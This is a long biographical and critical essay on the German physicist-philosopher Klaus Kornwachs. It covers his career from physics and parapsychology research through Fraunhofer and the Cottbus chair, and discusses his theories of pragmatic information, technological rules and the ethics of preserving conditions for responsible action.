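# Klaus Kornwachs: from physics to the philosophy of technology

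## How did a physicist come to study the philosophy of technology?

Klaus Kornwachs (born 1947) is a German physicist and philosopher who held the chair of philosophy of technology at the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus from 1992 to 2011. Philosophy of technology is the study of what technology is, what kind of knowledge it rests on, and how people should judge and shape it. He wrote a well-known German book of philosophy for engineers and comments on robots, artificial intelligence and work.

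Three terms help in following Kornwachs's career. The habilitation is a German postdoctoral qualification that traditionally entitles a scholar to hold a professorship, and candidates usually earn it with a second, larger thesis. Systems research studies how interacting parts behave as a whole, across physics, biology, organisations and society. Its researchers hope that a description that works for a cell or a thermostat will also help explain an office. Technology assessment estimates the consequences of a technology, such as how computers in a factory will affect jobs and training, to inform decisions about it.

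### Studies, 1966 to 1976

According to a curriculum vitae from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Klaus Kornwachs*, he studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at the universities of Tübingen, Freiburg and Kaiserslautern from 1966 to 1973. He earned a diploma in physics, roughly equal to a master's degree, on molecular spectroscopy, the study of the structure and motion of molecules through the light they absorb or give off. From 1974 he taught cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. In 1975 he was a visiting fellow at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst, and in 1976 he took a doctorate with a thesis in the analytic philosophy of language, which uses logic to study meaning and reference.

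The short biographies disagree about whether Kornwachs studied physics or philosophy first. In the Humboldt-Studienzentrum's *Einladung zum Festcolloquium anlässlich des 70. Geburtstags von Professor Dr. Klaus Kornwachs* (2017), a birthday invitation from the philosophy centre at the University of Ulm, he finishes physics and mathematics in Freiburg, joins a parapsychology institute, and only then takes up philosophy. The dates rule this out, because he received his doctorate in philosophy in 1976, before he worked at the institute in 1977 and 1978 and started at Fraunhofer in 1979. The Bertalanffy Center's *Klaus Kornwachs 70 years old*, a report on the same birthday by a centre for systems science, says he studied philosophy in Tübingen, then mathematics and physics in Freiburg, and then received the physics diploma and the doctorate. This version fits the dates and matches the order in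 which KIT lists the universities. It also complicates the Ulm centre's remark that Kornwachs is one of the few philosophers who came to the subject as a natural scientist, since he seems to have studied both subjects from the beginning.

A second mistake concerns the subject of his doctorate. PONS's *Prof. Klaus Kornwachs, TU Cottbus, Technik- und Kulturphilosophie*, an online dictionary entry that pairs a German biography with its English translation, has "Ph.D in Physics 1976" in the English but only "Promotion 1976" in the German, which means he received a doctorate but doesn't state the subject. The translator probably carried "physics" over from the diploma a few words earlier. KIT gives both the philosophical topic and the title Dr. phil., whereas a German physicist would normally become a Dr. rer. nat. Alibris' *Klaus Kornwachs*, a bookseller's author note, names Freiburg as the place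 of the doctorate, which is plausible because by 1975 he was writing papers with a physicist who worked there.

### Parapsychology and the limits of physics

The physicist was Walter von Lucadou. He and Kornwachs were brought together by parapsychology, an unusual subject for a spectroscopist. It deals with reports of telepathy and of psychokinesis, the supposed power to influence objects by thought alone. From 1977 to 1978 Kornwachs worked as a researcher in this field under the psychologist Hans Bender, at the Freiburg institute for "border areas of psychology". His collaboration with Lucadou began before this job and continued after it. Lucadou (2019), in *Homeopathy and the Action of Meaning*, cites their joint papers from 1975 to 1985.

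One of them is "The Problem of Reductionism from a System Theoretical Viewpoint", a 1983 article on how to connect physics with psychology, which Philosophie.ch's *Klaus Kornwachs* lists under a German journal for the philosophy of science. Reductionism here is the view that a complete physics would in principle yield the truths of psychology as well. Almost forty years later, Kornwachs cited the article in a paper of his own, published alongside those of Haßler, Ebeling and colleagues (2022) in *Leibniz Online*, the web journal of a Berlin learned society. He cited it for the claim that information has structural, cognitive, biological and sociological effects, and that no single level of description, including physics, can account for all of them. Suppose a letter brings news of a death. A physicist can describe the ink, the paper and the light that reaches the eye, but that description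 doesn't explain why one reader weeps and another shrugs.

If nobody can derive psychology from physics, the two sciences need some other link. Kornwachs finds it in general systems theory, the mathematical study of systems, associated with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. An investigator picks the variables to observe, lists the states the object can be in, and writes down a rule that leads from one state to the next. Physicists allow only rules that obey certain symmetries and conservation laws, such as the conservation of energy. Without that restriction, the same scheme can describe a cell, a person or an office. Physics becomes a special case that shares a form of description with psychology. In both fields, a message is something that changes the receiver's behaviour or inner structure. The change is physical in a physical system, while people call it understanding in a mind and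 a suitable reaction in a machine.

A "system" in this sense depends on the choices of the person describing it. In *System Ontology and Descriptionism*, Kornwachs (2004) examined the problems that arise when theorists treat systems as natural objects. One danger he named is essentialism, the assumption that a thing has a fixed inner nature that makes it what it is.

Kornwachs's evidence against reduction is largely a record of failed attempts. Linguists could not derive meaning from formal grammar, and information theorists could not use the statistics of a message to predict its effect on a particular receiver. A reductionist could reply that a full physical description of the message and receiver together might predict that effect, even if the message alone does not. In his 2022 paper, Kornwachs argues that even the simplest observation requires a model on the receiver's side, including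 some idea of what counts as a pattern, and that the models at one level do not reduce to those of the level below. Meeting the lower-level conditions is therefore necessary for understanding but not sufficient. This response restates his thesis more than it proves it. His more modest claim, that finding out what a message does requires observing the receiver, is better supported.

Lucadou took the shared ideas in a direction that most scientists reject. He uses them to explain alleged psychokinesis and the reported successes of homeopathy through "entanglement" between living things, a term he borrows from quantum physics. He concedes that most researchers doubt entanglement plays any role in living systems. But in his 2023 review of *Quanten, Komplementarität und Verschränkung in der Lebenswelt*, he also writes that he and Kornwachs developed their model for complex, self-organising systems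 in general. The argument about reduction depends only on the everyday fact that messages have effects, not on the paranormal.

### Stuttgart: factories, offices and a thesis on information

In 1979 Kornwachs moved to the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research. According to KIT, he worked at its Stuttgart institute for production engineering and automation (IPA) until 1981 and then, until 1992, at its sister institute for industrial engineering (IAO), which studies work and organisation. Alibris places him at the IAO for the whole period, but this looks like a simplification, since KIT's account is more specific. His last position there was head of the IAO's department for qualification research and technology assessment. Qualification research studies which skills a job requires and how workers can acquire them when the equipment changes.

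The job brought him close to the questions he later wrote books about. With the engineer Hans-Jörg Bullinger, who directed the IAO, he wrote a paper on people and work in the information society (1986) and another on information technology and human labour (1988). Both are listed on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography. He also continued his theoretical work, and in 1984 edited *Offenheit – Zeitlichkeit – Komplexität* ("Openness, temporality, complexity"), a volume on the theory of open systems. It includes a long chapter on complex systems that he wrote with Lucadou, and one by Christine and Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker on "error-friendliness". He lectured on simulation and modelling and, from 1983, on philosophy.

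The two strands met in his habilitation thesis, Kornwachs (1987), *Offene Systeme und die Frage nach der Information* ("Open systems and the question of information"). He submitted it in philosophy at the University of Stuttgart, and Fraunhofer's publication database lists it under the IAO. An open system, such as an organism or a company, exchanges matter, energy or signals with its surroundings. A closed system could not receive a message, so the question of what information does applies only to open systems.

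The concept that connects the two in Kornwachs's work is pragmatic information, meaning information measured by its effect on whoever or whatever receives it. He developed it against the standard theory of the American mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon's measure depends only on how probable each sign is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th sign, and H is the average number of bits per sign. The formula is indispensable for designing telephone lines, and it is blind to meaning. If one counts letter frequencies alone, a telegram and the same telegram with its letters shuffled get the same value. Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker proposed a different kind of measure in 1974, a product of two factors:

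I = E × B

E stands for *Erstmaligkeit*, or novelty, the part of a message that is new to the receiver. B stands for *Bestätigung*, or confirmation, the part the receiver already knows. Because the formula multiplies them, I falls to zero when either is missing. Lucadou illustrates this with jokes. A joke in a language the listener does not speak gets no laugh because there is no confirmation, and yesterday's joke gets none because there is no novelty. If the two shares add up to one, which is the simplest assumption, the product is largest when a message is half new and half familiar.

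On this view, information is relative to the receiver, so one person can learn a great deal from a report and another nothing. Communication also becomes a loop, because the sender has to observe the effect of the message and so becomes a receiver, while the receiver, by showing a reaction, becomes a sender. This connects information theory with control theory, the mathematics of feedback. There may also be a link to physics. The German word *Wirkung* means "effect" in ordinary speech and "action" in physics, the quantity with the dimension of energy multiplied by time. Kornwachs suggests that pragmatic information in physical systems could have that dimension.

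He set out the case in "Information und der Begriff der Wirkung" ("Information and the concept of effect"), a 1991 conference paper. It reviews the criticism of Shannon's measure and explains how pragmatic information could count as an action in the physicist's sense. Kornwachs argues that the concept makes sense only together with a theory of the receiving system, which may be a physical object or a machine that processes symbols. In both cases he finds pairs of complementary concepts with the same formal structure. Lucadou's example of such a pair is structure and function. A biologist who examines an animal's anatomy before its behaviour will get different results from one who starts with behaviour. Kornwachs acknowledged that the theory was far from finished, and by 2022 he regretted that hardly anyone had developed it further since the 1990s.

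Kornwachs's distinction between data and information in the *Leibniz Online* paper has aged less well. He argues that a computer stays stable while it processes data, merely storing, rearranging and passing it on, whereas information changes the person who takes it in. This fits a payroll program but is harder to maintain for software that learns, because its internal settings change with the data, and Kornwachs himself counts learning as a change in structure or behaviour.

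The theory had an obvious application to automation, which Kornwachs was employed to study. He wants to know how signs can steer material processes, and he gives production as an example: a machine tool reads a string of symbols and cuts metal accordingly. Technology assessment poses a similar problem. Nobody can predict the consequences of a new machine from its blueprint, just as nobody can predict the effect of a message from its letters. In both cases the investigator has to study the recipient, which for a machine includes the workers, their skills and the organisation around them. Kornwachs may not have reasoned in this order, but the similarity makes his move from physics to technology look less like a change of subject.

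From 1987 to 1989, according to KIT, he brought this expertise to the Bundestag, the German parliament, as an advisory member of its inquiry commission on technology assessment. Such commissions bring together members of parliament and outside experts to work on a long-range question. In 1988 he founded the German Society for Systems Research (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Systemforschung), which he also chaired. Its newsletter was another outlet for the theory, and around 1990 it published a short piece by him and a co-author on the physics of symbol processing.

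Kornwachs became an honorary professor of philosophy at Ulm in 1990. In 1991 the SEL Foundation, named after the telecommunications company Standard Elektrik Lorenz, gave him its research prize for technical communication. In September 1992 he left Fraunhofer for the chair in Cottbus.

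## What did he do at Cottbus, and which other posts did he hold?

Kornwachs came to Cottbus, near the Polish border in the former East Germany, when its technical university was little more than a year old. KIT dates his time in the chair from September 1992 to April 2011. According to *Former Staff Members*, a web page of BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg, the merged university that replaced the old one in 2013, he held the chair from 1993 after filling in as a substitute from 1992. These dates can both be right, since German universities often let a candidate run a vacant chair while the appointment goes through, and people naturally include that time in a curriculum vitae.

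### A philosopher among engineers

The state of Brandenburg founded the university by decree in July 1991. The plan was contested, as Schwarz (2022) describes in *Technik- und Wissenschaftsforschung an der BTU*, a talk by the holder of a related chair in Cottbus. The Wissenschaftsrat, which advises German governments on science and universities, saw no need for a technical university there because Berlin and Saxony already had enough places for engineers. Its inspectors visited in September 1992, the month Kornwachs started work.

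The founders had planned a fifth faculty for philosophy and social sciences, with three institutes and seventeen professorships. The ministry wanted it to be a "bracket" around the whole university, so that future engineers and scientists would also study some humanities. In July 1993 the council found serious flaws in this plan and advised the university to distribute the subjects among the other faculties, arguing that this would do more for cooperation between disciplines. Philosophy of technology went to the faculty of mechanical and electrical engineering, so Kornwachs had to make the case for his subject to engineers.

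### The inaugural lecture of 1994

Kornwachs gave his inaugural lecture, the public talk in which a new German professor presents the subject, on 19 October 1994. A university research magazine published a revised and shortened version as *Fortschritte und andere Schritte* (Kornwachs, 1999). The title, "steps forward and other steps", is a pun on *Fortschritt*, the German word for progress, which literally means "step forward".

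According to Kornwachs, belief in progress is younger than philosophy. Plato regarded every social change as a move away from a golden age, and thinkers in late antiquity tended to see history as cyclical. Christians saw it as a straight line from the creation to salvation. Enlightenment thinkers turned this into a worldly expectation that people would become wiser and better as their knowledge grew, which led engineers of the late nineteenth century to see themselves as makers of the modern world.

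Kornwachs argues that the word "progress" is empty unless there is a yardstick that keeps its meaning over time and can also identify a step backward. Physics has one, which he takes from the Munich philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller: a new theory is an advance on an old one if physicists can derive the old one from it as a special case. In Einstein's special relativity, for instance, the momentum of a body with mass m and speed v is

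p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If c goes to infinity, the root goes to 1 and Newton's p = mv is left. Nobody has a comparable test for societies, and what the nineteenth century counted as progress may look like the opposite in the twentieth. Without a yardstick the talk goes in a circle. People justify what they are doing by calling it progress, and they take it to be progress because they would hardly be doing it otherwise.

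He gives several reasons why the faith had soured by the 1990s. Enlightenment thinkers had promised that growing knowledge would make society more humane, but after Auschwitz and Hiroshima nobody could believe that this happens by itself. The idea had lost its moral force through overuse, and nationalists and fundamentalists were filling the gap. Even simple advances now took twice the effort, so the promises no longer matched what anyone could deliver.

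### Will science slow down?

The remark about effort leads to the lecture's main forecast. Kornwachs takes the argument from the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose book on scientific progress treats research as an economist might. Rescher counts breakthroughs, meaning major discoveries and revolutionary theories. Because researchers have already made the easier discoveries, each new one needs more equipment, money and people. Budgets cannot grow without limit, so breakthroughs become rarer.

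Kornwachs pictures this with the logistic curve, which economists use for markets that fill up. In its standard form it is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of results up to time t, K the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint, after which growth slows. Sales of colour televisions grew this way, then fell to replacement level. In quality control, he says, 95 per cent accuracy takes about half the effort of 99 per cent. His most extreme case is from particle physics, where experimenters would need ring-shaped accelerators several light-years across to reach the energies that interest theorists most.

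Technology would slow too. Rescher argues that when the equipment laboratories need becomes too expensive, demand for it falls and so does the incentive to improve it. Kornwachs adds that later technology builds on earlier science, so a slowdown in one carries over to the other.

He then offers a way out that he says Rescher does not discuss. Researchers move on to new subjects and problems, just as a merchant leaves a market when selling there becomes too expensive, or a politician drops a favourite topic once it stops winning elections. Each field follows its own logistic curve and eventually closes, while others open.

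This weakens the forecast more than Kornwachs admits. Suppose every field yields K results over its lifetime and a new field opens every T years. In the long run science then produces K/T results a year, and this rate stays constant even though each field eventually runs out of results. Science as a whole slows only if new fields yield fewer results or open less often. A defender of Rescher could reply that opening a field also gets more expensive, which may be true, but Kornwachs gives no evidence for it. He concedes that we can survey only sectors and leaves open whether the curve holds for the whole. Yet the summary at the head of the printed lecture still predicts a slowdown, at least in science.

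One of his own examples suggests the opposite. Genetic engineering, he says, offers so many possibilities that nobody can follow them all, and researchers resemble mushroom pickers who have time for only some of the paths through a wood. Hits become rare here because researchers are short of time, while plenty of possibilities remain, so anyone who could search faster would find more.

### No laws of history, and no invention machine

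Kornwachs sides with the philosopher Karl Popper on the course of history. Popper attacked historicism, the belief that scholars can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future. Regimes that claimed to know such laws had used them to justify violence. Kornwachs adds a reason from the theory of science. A prediction requires known starting conditions and something that stays the same from case to case, such as a law of nature, but historical events happen once and nobody can rerun them as an experiment. He compares history to evolution, where biologists can name the factors at work, such as mutation and selection, but can't say which species will come next.

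He also applies this argument to his hosts, saying that engineers who call technical progress irreversible are interpreting history too. He finds a totalitarian streak in the idea that nothing can stop it. This is a good point, but it is hard to reconcile with his own expectation of a slowdown. He could say that rising costs are an economic constraint rather than a law of history, but then he would need figures, not a curve taken from television sales.

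Inventions are also historical events, and Kornwachs finds this reassuring for engineers. He says that because nobody can predict inventions and discoveries, no "invention and discovery machine" will replace the engineer's ingenuity.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The premise excludes a machine that announces next year's inventions in advance, since anyone who could describe an invention in full would already have made it. But inventors don't work by prediction either. Kornwachs quotes Rudolf Diesel, who recalled that an idea usually emerges from laborious searching through many errors, by comparing and discarding. A machine could do the same by producing candidates, testing them, keeping the better ones and starting again. Evolution, which Kornwachs uses as a comparison, has produced eyes and wings in roughly this way without foresight. To show that a machine can't replace the engineer,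 he would need another premise, perhaps Diesel's remark that the idea itself comes by intuition, but he gives no reason why a machine couldn't have the equivalent.

A recent result in mathematics is a counterexample to the inference. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2, so the AI found a result they had not predicted. Engineering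 is harder in one respect, because a computer can check a proof, whereas people have to build, run and want an engine. The unpredictability of inventions therefore doesn't protect engineers from being replaced by AI, though how far AI will replace them remains open.

### Small steps

Kornwachs is more persuasive on the part about wanting the engine. He says that technology creates needs as well as meeting them, and that those who pay for research, seldom the engineers, decide what counts as progress. They then apply the term to whatever they have funded and achieved. He does not object to economic aims, provided that people calculate over as long a period as the consequences last. For him, the ethics of technology comes down to distributing its burdens and gains fairly.

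His alternative to the grand idea is a thousand small steps that relieve some existing injustice, suffering or shortage. This resembles Popper's preference for piecemeal reform. Both are attractive because people can usually agree that something hurts, even when they disagree about where history should be heading. But small steps may not add up if nobody coordinates them. In another passage of the lecture, Kornwachs says that everyone can see the environmental problem locally, yet the years after the 1992 Rio summit had shown that states could not act on it together.

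The biologist Hubert Markl had called progress a drug, and Kornwachs extends the comparison. He says that sensible alternatives can cure addiction, but bans do not. He proposes that people ask calmly whether they have the technology they need, and whether they need the technology they have. The first question reveals gaps, such as an illness for which nobody has developed a treatment. The second reveals surplus, and he complains in the lecture of devices with more functions than anyone can seriously use. He doesn't say who should determine what people need. That would have to come out of a conversation among those who develop, use, enjoy and suffer technology, and he insists that responsibility stays with them and cannot pass to "history".

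### What philosophy owes engineering students

A technical university has to prepare its students for that conversation. Kornwachs takes from the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker the idea that the natural sciences succeed partly because they leave certain questions unasked. Philosophers still ask those questions, and they should show young engineers how basic research, applied research and practice are connected, where today's ideas of science and work come from, and how people can organise responsibility. They should also supply arguments that keep both hostility to technology and enthusiasm for it from becoming ideology, but they can't provide a ready-made ethics.

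He told a story from forestry to colleagues who thought this useless. A practical man tells a professor, "You have never felled a tree with your fountain pen." The professor agrees, but replies that he has used it to write rules by which workers have felled millions of trees safely.

He also expected philosophers in the first half of the new century to turn to ecology, global justice and the changing nature of work, and theorists of science to turn to engineering. The turn to engineering was both a prediction and a plan for his own research.

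### The centre and the degrees

The university's Centre for Technology and Society provided this kind of teaching. According to Schwarz, every student had to take twelve "weekly hours" (one hour a week for one semester) of courses outside the main subject, eight of them from the centre. In 1990 the VDI, the association of German engineers, had recommended that such courses fill about a tenth of a degree. Kornwachs puts a whole degree at 160 to 200 weekly hours, so twelve hours come to between 6 and 7.5 per cent. That was below the VDI's target, but surveys of the time had found that engineering schools elsewhere praised such courses without requiring them.

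Kornwachs directed the centre from April 1997 to October 1998. The Humboldt-Studienzentrum implies that he did so for as long as he held the chair, but KIT and the author's note in the printed lecture both give the shorter period. In January 2002, more than three years after he stepped down, the Wissenschaftsrat recommended closing the centre because the rector's office could coordinate the courses. Ernst Sigmund, then rector, called the advice a great surprise. He also suggested a reason for it, which was that the centre had never become a coherent and active body because its chairs were scattered over all the faculties. If he was right, the 1993 decision to break up the planned faculty had also undermined the centre. Helga Thomas, the founding director, spoke in 2011 of a missed chance.

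By then Kornwachs had tried another approach, setting up a separate degree. The short biographies credit him with founding a bachelor's and a master's programme in "Culture and Technology" (*Kultur und Technik*) in 2006, but the university's records place the bachelor's before that year and the master's after it. The bachelor's regulations date from 19 May 2005, according to an official gazette (BTU Cottbus, 2008), and the university newspaper reported in January 2006 that the course had started that winter with 90 students (BTU Cottbus, 2006). The master's regulations date from 3 June 2008, according to a later gazette (BTU Cottbus, 2010).

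ZEvA, an agency that accredits German degrees, assessed the bachelor's degree in its *Bewertungsbericht* (2008). Its reviewers agreed that society needed people who understand the cultural effects of technology and can explain them to a wide public. They found that Cottbus differed from similar programmes elsewhere in requiring students to learn more engineering and natural science. They were less sure about graduates' job prospects, because although journalism, public relations and cultural management seemed plausible, there was no comparable degree from which to judge. They also advised teachers and students to jointly monitor the "massive" mixture of disciplines to spot weak points early.

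The chair and the degrees did not last. After Kornwachs left in 2011, Thomas Zoglauer ran the subject provisionally, and Suzana Alpsancar was guest professor from 2016 to 2018. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg states that the department no longer exists. Notes that still place Kornwachs at Cottbus, such as the heading of the PONS dictionary entry, are therefore out of date. Hanser, the publisher of Kornwachs's *AI and the Reinvention of Work*, gives the correct years in its author's note.

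The master's programme ended officially on 30 September 2023, although the president signed the decision only a year later, according to BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Bekanntmachung über die Aufhebung von Studiengängen* (2024). The university had planned to replace it with "Transformation Studies", which Witzmann's *New international Master's degree programs at BTU* (2024) announced for the winter of 2024. "Digital Society" replaced the bachelor's degree and began in the winter of 2022, with a similar concern but a narrower subject. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Digital Society degree programme starts* describes a course on how digital technology changes work, culture and politics, with some engineering and the ethics of AI and robots.

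Some of the teaching also continues. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Semester overview* for winter 2026 lists a course on technology in science and philosophy that begins with the history of the philosophy of technology. The course is open to students in several programmes, including those still enrolled in the "Culture and Technology" bachelor's.

### Other posts

Kornwachs became an honorary professor at Ulm in 1990, two years before he went to Cottbus, and kept the post throughout his time there. In Germany this title goes to someone who teaches at a university without holding a salaried chair there. According to the Humboldt-Studienzentrum, his seminars at Ulm drew many students from the start, and he continued to teach there after 2011. Since 2013 he has also been an honorary professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, at a centre for "intelligent urbanization". KIT lists visiting professorships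 at the technical universities of Vienna and Budapest. Hanser's note adds visits to Stuttgart, Dalian in China and Stellenbosch in South Africa, but gives no dates and doesn't distinguish professorships from fellowships.

Kornwachs held two offices that brought him close to the engineering profession. One was head of the division "Society and Technology" at the VDI, whose advice on teaching he had quoted in 1994. KIT's curriculum vitae gives two dates for when he began. Its summary has 2001 to 2009, as does the Ulm centre. Its detailed list has him chairing the division from January 2003 to January 2009, and says the division was called "People and Technology" until its name changed a year after he started. The detailed entry seems more reliable for the chairmanship because it gives months and the old name, and 2001 may mark an earlier role in the division.

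The other office was at acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, of which he is a full member. He chaired the jury of its prize for technology journalism from January 2004. From 2006 he led its topic network on engineering sciences and innovation, a standing group of experts from several disciplines, and from January 2007 the one on fundamental questions of the engineering sciences. Kornwachs and the engineer Günter Spur wrote the foreword to acatech (2018), a volume on innovation from the academy's discussion series. In the opening chapter, Kornwachs asks what drives technology and considers the market, power and morality, returning to his 1994 point about who decides what counts as progress. He no longer leads the group on fundamental questions. acatech's *Fundamental Questions in Science and Engineering Working Group* lists him as a member in 2026 and Michael Decker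 of the Deutsches Museum as speaker.

In 2011 he set up his own Office for Culture and Technology, which shares its name with the Cottbus degrees. It must have opened quickly, because its name appears on his slides for a talk in Konstanz on 9 May, weeks after he left the chair. In that talk, *Falsche Belohnungssysteme in der Technik* (Kornwachs, 2011), he discussed overengineering and the "false reward systems" behind it. His inaugural lecture seventeen years earlier had also criticized machines that do more than anyone needs.

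## What are his main ideas about technology?

Kornwachs's complaint about superfluous functions is part of a larger theory of technology, which he worked out mostly at Cottbus. The theory starts with logic. Kornwachs thinks engineers have their own kind of knowledge, while many natural scientists regard engineering as applied physics, a lesser kind of knowledge that takes its truths from elsewhere. He tries to support his view by comparing the sentences in which physicists and engineers write down what they know.

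### From laws to rules

He begins with a distinction by the philosopher Mario Bunge. A physicist's law has the form "if A, then B": if a current flows through a wire, the wire gets warm. An engineer's technological rule has the form "to get B, try A", or "B per A" for short: to warm a room, send a current through a wire. In *A Formal Theory of Technology?* (1998), Kornwachs calls the step between them the pragmatic syllogism:

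If A → B, and someone wants B, then try B per A.

People take this step all the time, but it isn't a deduction. The law only describes what happens, while the rule tells someone what to do, and no description yields an instruction unless somebody adds a goal. Laws and rules also face different tests. A law is true or false, and a rule is effective or ineffective. Following Bunge, Kornwachs compares them case by case:

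| Does A happen? | Does B happen? | Law: "if A, then B" | Rule: "to get B, try A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | effective |
| yes | no | false | ineffective |
| no | yes | true | open |
| no | no | true | open |

Logicians treat an if-then sentence as true whenever its first half is false, so the law counts as true in the last two rows. The rule is undecided there because nobody has tried it. In Kornwachs's example, physicists trust their laws about black holes although they can't experiment on one.

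The failed rule in the second row would refute the law if A had really occurred. But Kornwachs distinguishes A as a statement from A as an action, and what people do may not match the statement exactly. Take the rule "to get a firm egg, boil it for eight minutes". A cook who follows it on a high mountain gets a runny egg, because water boils at a lower temperature there. The physics of boiling still holds, and even explains why the rule failed. A rule's success doesn't prove the law behind it either, since navigators steered safely for centuries using an astronomy in which the sun circled the earth.

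Practitioners can therefore use a rule without knowing the law behind it, and for most of history they had to. Kornwachs develops this point in *Technologisches Wissen* ("Technological knowledge", 2010), a volume he edited from an acatech conference, and at book length in *Strukturen technologischen Wissens* ("Structures of technological knowledge", 2012). In practice, he adds, A brings about B only to some degree and also has side effects. He therefore extends the rule so that one should try A only if that degree is enough and if people can accept, reduce, repair or compensate for the side effects they foresee. This makes value judgments part of technical knowledge.

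The 2010 chapter also sketches a calculus of rules, with "effective" and "ineffective" in place of "true" and "false". Kornwachs in effect fills the two open cells of the table with "effective" to make the calculus match ordinary logic. But then a rule that nobody has tried counts as effective, and the difference he started from disappears.

His boldest claim comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, in which O(X) means "X ought to be the case". The obvious version of the pragmatic syllogism is

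[(A → B) ∧ O(B)] → O(A)

and Kornwachs finds that he can't prove it. He can prove only what he calls negative versions, such as these two:

[(A → ¬B) ∧ O(B)] → O(¬A)

[(¬A → ¬B) ∧ O(B)] → O(A)

Kornwachs holds that someone pursuing a goal should avoid whatever would prevent it and do whatever it requires. He concludes that people never bring about what they want directly and can only prevent what they don't want. On this view, a machine is a filter on natural processes. The walls of an engine's cylinder, for instance, stop the hot gas from spreading sideways, so that it can only push the piston.

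The formulas don't support this conclusion, though it is a memorable picture of a machine. The first one fails because A may be only one of several ways to get B. Salt melts the ice on a path, for example, but a shovel would also clear it. The last formula covers means that have no substitute, and it directly requires doing A. A pilot who wants to take off has to gain speed, which is a direct action. Kornwachs has instead found the difference between a sufficient means and a necessary one.

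In his 1994 lecture, Kornwachs had already called the path from law to rule only the flattering side of the story. It makes science the mother of technology, but technology, he said, has many fathers. He thought the reverse step had shaped history more. In that step, rules about means and ends become causes in society through the needs that technology creates. For example, once enough people follow the rule "to reach a job in the next town, try a car", shops and employers move out to the main road, the bus company drops the route, and anyone without a car can no longer get to work. More people then buy cars. Such causes can't be laws of history, which he rejects in the same lecture. They last only as long as the arrangements behind them, so in this example a new bus line could let people get to work without a car again.

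### Preserving the conditions for responsibility

Kornwachs bases his ethics on prevention. Far more outcomes are unwanted than wanted, so no engineer can exclude all the bad ones. Kornwachs wrote in 1998 that the most anyone can do is try to "maintain the conditions for responsible actions of all potentially involved persons", and perhaps of institutions. He named a book after this principle, *Das Prinzip der Bedingungserhaltung* ("The principle of preserving conditions", 2000).

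These conditions follow from his account of responsibility in *Ethics and Engineering* (2004). People answer to somebody, such as a court or a boss, for what they have freely chosen to do, so anyone who takes away their choice also takes away their responsibility. In a lecture in Konstanz, *Wieviel Philosophie braucht die Ingenieurskunst?* (2018) ("How much philosophy does engineering need?"), he gives dilemmas and forced situations as examples of what engineers must not impose on others.

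One of his cases is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that built the booster rockets argued against launching in the cold until a manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Kornwachs writes that a NASA manager said this to the engineer Roger Boisjoly, but according to Boisjoly, one manager at the rocket company said it to another. Kornwachs uses the story to illustrate a conflict of roles. It fits his principle at least as well, since nobody had told the crew about the warning, so they could not decide whether to take the risk.

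The obvious comparison is with Hans Jonas, whose *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979, in English *The Imperative of Responsibility*) set out an ethics for technological civilisation. Theis (2019) notes that the book became a reference work for the environmental movement, which read it selectively. Jonas's imperative is to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth.

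Kornwachs believes his principle is "presumably more general than other imperatives", and by 2004 he was calling it a generalisation of Kant's categorical imperative, the test of whether everyone could act on the same maxim. It does apply to smaller-scale cases than Jonas's. Jonas's imperative rules out a nuclear war but hardly applies to a supplier who locks a hospital into equipment that its doctors can't check. Kornwachs's principle covers both, because neither the dead nor doctors who can't check their equipment can act responsibly.

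In other respects Jonas's ethics covers more than Kornwachs's principle. Jonas held that there is a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist. Kornwachs's principle may not imply this duty, because if humanity died out peacefully and by choice, it is hard to say whose conditions for responsible action anyone would have destroyed. Jonas's model case is the newborn child, whose helplessness is enough to oblige the adults around it. Kornwachs's principle seems to protect the child mainly as a future responsible adult, and it seems not to protect animals at all. The two also differ about fear. Jonas wanted decision-makers to give bad forecasts priority over good ones, while Kornwachs warns that voicing fears in public can lead people to expect unacceptable effects more often.

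The principle is least helpful when every option could reduce people's choices. Kornwachs's example is nuclear power. Continuing to use it risks another Chernobyl, while some feared that stopping might cause energy shortages and economic collapse. Either outcome would leave many people with few choices, and the principle doesn't rank the two. He accepts that no ethics can remove all such conflicts. For some of them, he borrows priority rules from other philosophers, such as the rule that individuals' moral rights come before utility.

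### The shell around a device and the surplus inside it

An engineer who wants to leave other people room to decide has to consider more than the device itself. Kornwachs uses the term "organisational shell" for the organisation and rules that equipment needs to work. The idea builds on the work of Günter Ropohl, a German philosopher of technology who counted people and their actions, from design to disposal, as part of technology. Kornwachs points out that a car is useless without fuel stations and spare parts, and a refrigerator is useless without somebody to keep it supplied. The shell of a personal computer includes technical standards, laws, software suppliers, training and other people to communicate with.

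The shell can matter as much as the machine. In a talk in South Africa in 2022, Kornwachs noted that the distance Germans drove in passenger cars more than doubled between 1970 and 2000 while the number of deaths fell. The reasons he gave include parts of the car, such as airbags and crumple zones, and parts of the shell, such as speed limits and limits on alcohol.

Over-engineering means building in more functions than users need or can handle. In his 2011 lecture on false rewards, Kornwachs reproduced a letter from a woman who had bought a radio alarm clock. She and her husband, both graduates who worked with computers, spent about four hours between them on the manual. The clock then woke them an hour early with a beep instead of music, and she unplugged it. In his railway example, the burden of the shell falls on passengers, who have to match their plans to the railway's pricing system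 to buy a ticket from the machine.

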